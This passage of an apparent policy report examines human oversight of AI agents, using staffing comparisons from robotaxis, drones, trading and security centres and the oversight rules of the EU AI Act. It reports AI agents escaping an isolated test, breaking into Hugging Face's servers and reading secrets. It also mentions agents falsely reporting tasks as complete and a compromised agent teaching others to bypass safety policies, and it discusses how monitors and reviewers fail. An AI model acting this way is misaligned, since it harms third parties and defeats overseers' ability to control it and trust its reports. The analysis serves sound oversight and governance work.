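OpenAI could not realistically have addressed the first failure by hiring people to read the sessions directly, because there were tens of thousands of agents and some transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

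The second is less clear-cut. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. A second reviewer on 27 June might have argued for stopping the test, particularly one who had heard about the agents' internet access in May. But a larger team spreads information across more people, and OpenAI already had trouble passing it on. Requiring anyone who handled an alert to read a shared record of unusual agent behaviour would have been a cheaper remedy than adding reviewers.

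The agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so more staff on duty on 19 July might have stopped them in time. This is the strongest case for extra reviewers, but it concerns the damage inside OpenAI, since the break-in at Hugging Face was already over.

As for the fourth, OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests it was unclear in July who had these powers. It was also still building a tool to find and halt tests across the company. A reviewer who recognises an attack but then has to find someone with the authority to stop it, and then every running copy, isn't much better off than one who notices the attack later.

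### What case reports cannot show

Case reports give a poor estimate of how often oversight fails, because companies rarely publish incidents they catch early. A session that a monitor pauses after two minutes usually harms no one and gets no news coverage. OpenAI's account of its September case, in which a person began reviewing within about 20 minutes, is an exception, and the company had an obvious interest in publishing it. Case reports also leave out incidents that nobody has noticed. The published cases could therefore make oversight look worse or better than it is.

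Most of these incidents also happened in tests with normal safeguards removed. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In early experiments, its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it checked. OpenAI obtained these results itself, after the event, but the July failure rates are still a poor guide to how an ordinary coding agent would behave. The times apply more widely, since an agent with the same access could move just as fast in a customer's systems.

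METR, an outside investigator, could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, so it didn't assess the warnings in May or the response on 19 July. It has called for fuller inquiries that would trace misbehaviour back to training and assess whether a company's remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that these could take weeks or months. Such inquiries should also cover who saw each alert, what they already knew, whether they could stop the agents themselves, and why they decided as they did, because these facts mattered more on 27 June than anything the agents wrote.

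## Staffing in fields that already supervise machines remotely

Companies that run AI agents publish almost nothing about how many people watch the agents. Operators of driverless cars, drones, trading algorithms and corporate networks faced this question earlier, and some of their figures are public. The jobs differ so much that a staffing figure means little without its date and a description of what each person does.

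### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars.

The ratio of cars to assistants may overstate how independent the cars are, because it counts cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars together drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour. If a working robotaxi averages 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were driving at once, or 23 per assistant.

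The 70 are also only the people on shift. If each seat filled around the clock takes five employees, Waymo would need about 350, or one for every nine cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company "employs" 70 remote operators, which would understate the workforce about fivefold. By October the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). Dividing that fleet by February's 70 assistants would give 57 cars for each, which is too high if Waymo has added assistants since.

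Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since left the business, had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The New York Times counted the whole operations staff and reported 1.5 workers per car. Both figures could be correct, since the second would include people who never answer a car's request.

Cruise also disclosed that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, with a session every four to five miles (Gizmodo, 2023). At those rates, one assistant would be busy between 30% of the time (fifteen cars at 2%) and 80% of the time (twenty cars at 4%). Cruise's staffing is therefore roughly consistent with how often its cars needed help. Nobody outside Waymo can check Waymo's numbers in the same way.

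In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often people help their cars remotely. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the rate a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that different companies' rates aren't comparable.

Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit on how often its cars can request help. Seventy assistants work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which comes to about 340 miles of driving per assistant-hour. If a request took 30 seconds and assistants were busy 70% of the time, each could answer 84 an hour, or one for every four miles. Waymo's cars could therefore request help as often as Cruise's did in 2023 without overloading the staff. The ratio of 43 to one is compatible with that rate, but also with one a tenth as high, which would leave the assistants mostly idle.

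### Answering a question or driving the car

The seven companies' replies to Markey, which his office published together, describe quite different jobs. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) describes assistants for driverless trucks who can give advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate.

| Company | What a remote worker can do | Published working pattern |
|---|---|---|
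| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Overlapping nine-hour shifts |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve one the car proposes | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row |

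At May Mobility, the assistant is in the loop when a car asks to go beyond the driving behaviour the company has already approved. A human agent is also in the loop at Motional, where a car in an unusual spot stops, proposes a plan and asks the agent to approve it.

Waymo's arrangement is harder to label because its car keeps making its own decisions while a request is open. Waymo claims in its letter that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. Cruise's chief executive made a similar point in 2023, according to Teslarati. This is a fair objection to counting raw requests, but a company could address it by publishing how many requests a person answered.

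Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so nobody is on the loop in the sense used for agents. The 43-to-one ratio measures how many machines one person can serve when the machines initiate the requests, not how many agents one person could watch.

A remote driver is in the loop in the older engineering sense, as the part of the system that corrects its errors moment by moment. One person can drive only one car at a time. Tesla allows remote driving only after other measures have failed and the car is stationary. A California law, SB 1246, also separates the two jobs. According to Infobae, from July 2028 people who drive cars remotely will need to be based in the United States and hold a US licence.

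Delay matters far more when a remote worker steers a car than when they answer its questions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found average one-way delays of between 80 and 300 milliseconds and treated the variation as a serious risk. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, which would be dangerous if a remote worker were steering. But Waymo's assistants take seconds to reply, so the extra tenth of a second to reach its centres in the Philippines makes little difference, whereas a queue for assistants would make much more.

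Remote assistants' answers also need to be correct. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but this one evidently didn't. A car can often detect an obstacle in a suggested path, but if it asks a person because it can't interpret a scene, it has little basis for overruling the reply. An AI agent that asks whether a branch is still in use also has little basis for overruling the answer.

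### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed some cars.

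During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). KQED describes the figure as more than 1,500 robotaxis, but Waymo had about 1,200 cars in the Bay Area even in October 2026, so some cars must have stopped more than once. A 911 dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

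Such a surge would quickly overwhelm ordinary staffing. Suppose requests normally keep 49 of the 70 assistants busy, leaving 30% free, and a quarter of those requests come from one city. If that city's requests rise fivefold, the work needs 98 people. With 70 on duty and 30 seconds per request, the queue grows by 56 requests a minute.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but management and software are hard to separate here because Waymo had chosen the rule that made the cars request human help. Its first remedy was to change the software so that cars with information about an outage can proceed more decisively. Waymo also says it improved staffing for emergencies, but at a hearing in March it wouldn't say how many people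 it had added.

The cars' safe fallback, which is to stop, also caused some of the trouble. One stopped car is usually only a nuisance, but Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if each assistant sees only one car's request at a time. Agents that share a server or a code repository could block each other similarly.

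Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a better precaution in its reply to Markey. It tracks how busy its assistants are and can call in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available to passengers. A company running agents could do the last of these more easily, by delaying new sessions whenever its reviewers fall behind.

### One pilot, one drone or several hundred

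The basic US rule for small commercial drones, Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, allows a remote pilot to fly only one aircraft at a time. The agency has waived this limit for light shows in which one pilot is responsible for hundreds of drones.

At the other extreme, the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper has a basic crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator. Filling both seats around the clock for one aircraft takes about ten people by the earlier calculation, not counting the staff who launch it, maintain it or study its video.

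One pilot can supervise hundreds of light-show drones because the task is predictable, not because the drones are especially intelligent. They fly a rehearsed route over an area that the organisers have cleared, and the pilot mostly decides whether to start or abort the whole show. A Reaper's crew has to follow unscripted events. An agent that applies the same tested change to 500 files is closer to the light show, while one investigating an unfamiliar fault needs closer supervision, more like a Reaper's.

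In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond a pilot's sight, with "flight coordinators" overseeing largely automated aircraft. These coordinators are on the loop. How many are needed depends heavily on what a drone does when its radio link fails. Many drones fly home or land by themselves, but one that had to wait in the air for instructions would need someone available at every moment.

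### Two watchers and five seconds

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, specifies who must watch trading algorithms and what tools they need, but EU law doesn't set how many algorithms each trader may watch. As adopted, the regulation requires investment firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time whenever they are sending orders to a market. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must a risk manager or a separate risk control function. The risk staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions.

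Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, a power the regulation calls "kill functionality", and its compliance staff must have direct contact at all times with the people who can use it. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader each order came from. OpenAI lacked a quick way to find every run in July 2026.

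In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital made over four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. At that average rate, an alert that took five seconds to appear would have come after about 7,400 trades. Stopping the software a minute after the alert might still have kept the loss closer to $11 million.

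Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the faulty trading, because an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading went wrong, staff removed new code from seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. A kill function is valuable partly because it lets people stop a system before they understand what is wrong.

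For this reason the regulation also requires firms to set automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they reach the market. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. An AI agent could have a similar limit on deletions. The first five might run under a monitor's supervision, for example, and the sixth would wait for a person.

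### Alerts that nobody opens

Staff in security operations centres, who look for intruders in an organisation's computer systems, do the work most like reading a monitor's flags. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 security analysts by Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks, teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said they couldn't deal with 67% of them. They considered 83% of the alerts false alarms.

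Those figures are the analysts' own estimates, and Vectra benefits if customers think their present tools produce too much noise. They are also three years old, and many centres have since handed some of the sorting to AI. But even half the reported volume would be a heavy load. At three minutes each, reading all 4,484 daily alerts would keep more than nine people busy around the clock. To give reviewers some time to spare, one organisation would need 13 or 14 seats and nearly 70 employees to fill them.

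If the unread alerts contained the same share of genuine ones as the rest, each team would miss about 500 genuine alerts a day. The actual number is probably lower, because analysts try to open the most serious alerts first. But they rely on the software's severity score to do this, so a threat that the software scores too low will tend to end up at the bottom of the queue.

Security centres have no general fallback equivalent to a driverless car pulling over. Staff can disconnect a laptop with little harm, but disconnecting a hospital's records system may do more harm than the suspected intrusion. If nobody acts, the intruder continues, just as an AI agent usually keeps working when nobody answers an alert about it.

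### What carries over to AI agents

| Field | Calls for attention | Time to harm | If nobody acts | Likeness of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Every 4–5 miles at Cruise in 2023 | Seconds, which the car must handle itself | The car decides or stops | High, with rare surprises |
| Drones | From one decision per show to constant control | Seconds to minutes | Many land or return | High for fixed routes |
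| Trading | Continuous watching, plus alerts | Seconds | Automatic limits stop some orders | Fairly high |
| Security centres | Thousands of alerts a day | Minutes to weeks | The intrusion continues | Mixed |
| AI agents | From one in four hours to one a minute per session, in the earlier examples | Under a second to weeks | Depends on the default | Low across different tasks |

Agents can usually stop without getting in anyone's way, which is a clear advantage over cars. When a coding agent pauses before a deletion, its user loses some time. The exception is a half-finished task, such as moving a live database, so a company should decide beforehand at which points the agent can safely wait.

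One weakness of the robotaxi model is that it relies on the machine to detect when it needs help. A car can measure some of its own uncertainty, for example when it can't find a clear path. But an agent can be wrong without detecting any uncertainty, as in the tax-fix session, so companies can't assume that an agent that asks few questions is making few mistakes.

Road scenes also resemble each other enough for training to transfer. Waymo tests its assistants on each type of request before they may answer it, retrains them every six months, and withdraws certification after a mistake. Even so, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 to 6%, so assistants now need different skills even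 within one field. Reviewers of agents face still more variety. Any driver can recognise a blocked lane, but only a few colleagues may know whether a branch matters. Certifying reviewers by type of request would help if the software also sent each request to someone who knows the system concerned.

Having a second watcher, as in trading, would also work well for overseeing AI agents. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a long session, the employee who wants the task finished can decide to resume it. After serious alerts, a company could require someone outside that employee's team to approve resuming the session. Requiring a second person's approval for every permission prompt would be too expensive, but serious alerts should be rare.

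No field's ratio carries over by itself. Suppose a company copied Waymo's and assigned one reviewer to 43 agent sessions, each making 60 tool calls an hour. Using the rates from the earlier staffing examples, the reviewer's workload would depend almost entirely on what the company asked them to read:

| What the reviewer handles | Requests an hour | Time per request | Work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
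| Irreversible actions | 21 | 1 minute | 21 minutes |
| A monitor's flags | 11 | 3 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Every tool call | 2,580 | 10 seconds | 7 hours 10 minutes |

At the same ratio, the reviewer is idle for most of the hour in the first case, and the last case requires seven people. A company that publishes only "one reviewer per 43 agents" hasn't shown whether its reviewers have time to do the work. It would also need to publish how many requests reach a person, how long each one takes and what share nobody answers, both for an average hour and for its busiest one, since Waymo's 70 assistants were probably sufficient on most evenings before the power failed.

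## What laws require of human overseers

Companies can usually keep those figures private without breaking the law. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed general rules on human oversight, but they set no staffing ratio. They will cover only some agents and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act covers AI systems classed as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers (the companies that develop a system and supply it under their own name) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.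 Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing its usual mistakes, and seeing its tool calls as well as its own summary |
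| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that a tidy plan or a monitor's clearance makes approval feel safe |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Being able to tell what a command will do |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refusing a tool call or restoring a file |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting the agent and its subagents without leaving a database half moved |

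The clause on automation bias requires providers to help overseers remain aware of the tendency, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers resist it. A reviewer can complete a course on automation bias and still approve a dangerous command.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the list naively relies on people being able to follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. It also says that a kill switch needs triggers that somebody can specify in advance, which is true only of automatic switches. A person with a stop button instead has to notice the problem in time, which in the tax-fix session would have meant within about a second.

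The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds little if both reviewers tend to mistake the same lookalikes for a match.

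### No preferred loop and no staffing ratio

Apart from that rule on biometrics, Article 14 doesn't specify whether a person must approve actions beforehand or may watch and step in. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present, so supervision in the loop or on the loop could comply. But the override has to be effective, which is hard to claim for an on-the-loop supervisor when the agent's actions are instant and irreversible.

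According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a company that has people review everything its agents do complies with the wording of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. Such a company may not comply with the wording either, because Article 14 includes the word "effectively", and a reviewer with ten seconds per command may not meet that standard.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires the level of oversight to be chosen for each action, and that no existing system for enforcing rules on running agents does this. This would be a sensible way to supervise an agent, since reading a file and deleting a branch need different oversight. The legal interpretation is less certain, because Article 14 ties oversight to the risks of the system as a whole and doesn't mention single actions.

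The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it sets no ratio of overseers to agents, no maximum shift and no response time. EU lawmakers have been more precise elsewhere, such as in the five-second limit on alerts in algorithmic trading. "Necessary support" could plausibly include enough colleagues to keep the queue short, but no court has yet decided this.

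*Regulating AI Agents* also points out that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but doesn't clearly require deployers to carry them out. Deployers may still be bound indirectly, because they must follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. What deployers must do then depends largely on how the provider writes the instructions, and a deployer told only to "review the agent's work regularly" would have to do very little.

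### Which agents count as high-risk

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act's definitions of AI systems and models cover them. An agent can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Or its provider may intend it for certain uses in the eight areas of Annex III, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

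AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents. Such an agent may carry few duties under the Act, but it may become high-risk if a company connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The company may then also take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design for oversight, according to the copy of Article 25 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The original provider must help with technical information and access, unless it has clearly said that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

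The coding agent in the tax-fix session would normally fall outside both annexes, so neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply to the deletion. General-purpose agents are less clearly excluded. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits its use. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes the banned uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

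Under the draft guidelines, putting a person in the loop doesn't take an agent out of the high-risk class, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Human oversight is one of the law's requirements for high-risk systems.

These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. After the amendment, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products. The law firm Steptoe reports that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contain both articles. Systems on the market before the rules apply generally come under them only after a significant change in design. Vendors update agents often, so many agents could quickly lose this exemption, depending on which updates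 count as significant.

### Agents inside the laboratories

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum for Apollo Research, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers agents that a laboratory uses only internally. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which by definition includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. On this reading, the Act covers a company's internal coding agent if staff in Dublin use it, even if no customer does.

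Two exemptions could remove it again. Article 2(6) exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow and borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which separates scientific from product-oriented research by scale and purpose. Under that test, training a small model to study deception would be scientific, but using an agent to improve a commercial model's training would not. He accepts that scale is an imperfect guide, since research at CERN's particle collider is scientific despite its large scale.

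Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live servers during a test. OpenAI had meant the test to be isolated, so it is unclear whether the escape made it real-world testing.

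Whether the EU AI Act covers a laboratory's internal coding agent may make little difference to human oversight. Article 14 requires oversight only for high-risk systems, and improving software is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. A laboratory could therefore run such agents without any human overseer and still comply with Article 14.

The Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to report serious incidents. The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and that the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion was never released. Pistillo suggests that the duties could still apply to an unreleased model because, under one of the Act's recitals, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the same recital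 excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, but it doesn't prescribe how many people should watch the agents or how quickly they must respond.

### When a nominal reviewer isn't enough

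An older EU law, the 2018 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already limits what a company can achieve by adding a person who merely clicks "approve". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

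European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating certain drivers' accounts. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

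The SCHUFA ruling could affect agents that recommend an action and wait for approval. If an agent recommends rejecting loan applications and an employee almost always agrees, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. A high approval rate alone wouldn't be conclusive, but the company would need evidence that the employee examined the cases.

California's privacy regulator adopted similar rules on automated decisions in 2025, with compliance due from January 2027. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Neither these rules nor the GDPR would normally apply to the deletion in the tax-fix session, since the agent wasn't making a decision about a person.

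### Guidance and standards for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to require human approval at certain checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends training reviewers, checking whether their oversight works and adding automated monitoring. The framework is much more specific than Article 14 about when to put someone in the loop, but it leaves staffing to the company.

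The United States has no general federal statute on supervising AI agents in real time. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight and operator training for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum governs the agencies' own use of AI and doesn't set general duties for private companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, but its standards are usually voluntary.

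European technical standards could eventually turn Article 14 into requirements that engineers can test. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that such a standard must deal with agents that evade oversight. It cites agents that reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise, and a compromised agent that taught others to bypass safety policies. A standard that required only a readable report from the agent would miss both problems.

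*Regulating AI Agents* expected the standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026 and says their delay was a key reason for postponing the duties. It also warns that industry dominates the committee writing the standards. Vendors know best what is technically feasible, but they have an interest in a standard that their current permission prompts already meet.

### Ben Green's case against mandated oversight

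Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that laws of this kind protect people. His 2022 article "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" surveyed 41 policies from around the world. The argument has four steps:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes and prevent harm.
2. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice, override good advice and gain little from explanations.
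3. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt flawed systems that they might otherwise have rejected.
4. When such a system does harm, blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the error, instead of on those who built or chose the system.

If all four steps hold, a rule that requires human oversight can do more harm than having no such rule. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

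The experiments on people who approve agents' actions provide considerable support for the second step, although catch rates varied widely between experiments. The third step is harder to establish because nobody can observe which systems a government would have rejected without the promise of oversight. Companies that sell agents also don't always rely on that promise. Anthropic, for example, cited its testers' poor results as a reason to have a classifier handle most approvals.

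The AI Act partly addresses the fourth step by placing its duties on providers and deployers, not on individual reviewers. But an employer can still discipline the employee who clicked "allow", whose name will be in the log. A fair inquiry would also consider how many prompts the employee had faced that day and what each one displayed.

In their 2023 article "Humans in the Loop", Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that people serve several purposes in automated systems besides correcting errors, such as protecting the dignity of those affected, giving reasons for a decision or slowing a process down. A reviewer who catches few errors might still be worth having for one of these purposes, but that doesn't justify relying on the reviewer to stop dangerous commands. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to state what each overseer is for.

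Other researchers think oversight can work under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that overseers need enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that reacting to an agent's behaviour has structural limits and proposes starting oversight earlier, with designs that people can inspect. Both positions are compatible with Green's proposal, because a company that has created good conditions for oversight should be able to show that it works.

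Evidence that human reviewers are effective also goes out of date. A reviewer who reliably catches one model's mistakes may miss those of its successor, so approval before first use would need to be followed by regular retesting. If Green's standard requires an agency to show that its human reviewers are effective, the agency should have to show the same for an AI monitor that replaces them.

The AI Act contains a weak version of Green's first stage. Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, and they must normally report the results to the market surveillance authority. The Act does not require them to prove that the oversight works, and it does not give the public a vote.

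### What would count as evidence

An operator that wanted to meet Green's standard, or to show a regulator that its systems are "effectively" overseen, would need records of what its reviewers do. An organisational chart doesn't show whether the people assigned to review can do the job. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to such a chart as proof of human oversight and assume that is enough.

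*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the abilities that Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects of overseers, such as interpreting outputs, overriding decisions and interrupting the system. An operator could record these abilities on a checklist or test each one. Tests cost more, but they can reveal that a reviewer with all the formal powers rarely uses them correctly.

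| What the operator claims | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise danger | Training certificates | Catch rate on planted cases, with the share of harmless actions they refuse |
| They have enough time | A job description | Time per decision and length of the queue, including the busiest hour |
| They can see what matters | A screenshot of the prompt | Tests of whether they can predict a command's effects |
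| They can stop the agent | A written policy | Drills that time the interval from an alert to the last running copy stopping |
| They use their own judgement | A high approval rate | Records of refusals, and what happened when a manager disagreed |

If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 79% to 96%, so the operator shouldn't claim to have proved a 90% catch rate. Short decision times are a warning sign only for cases that need careful reading. A command that lists files, for example, doesn't need a minute of review.

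The operator may have to collect much of this itself. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the AI system's automatically generated logs, but these may not record when a reviewer opened a prompt, what it displayed or how many other prompts were waiting. Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough to investigate damage that is noticed late, such as a missing backup that nobody needs until the following year.

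The claim that a reviewer has authority is the easiest of these to test and one of the easiest to overstate. A reviewer on a night shift may have a stop button and still hesitate to halt an expensive training run without calling a manager. An unannounced drill at three in the morning would show whether the reviewer presses the button.
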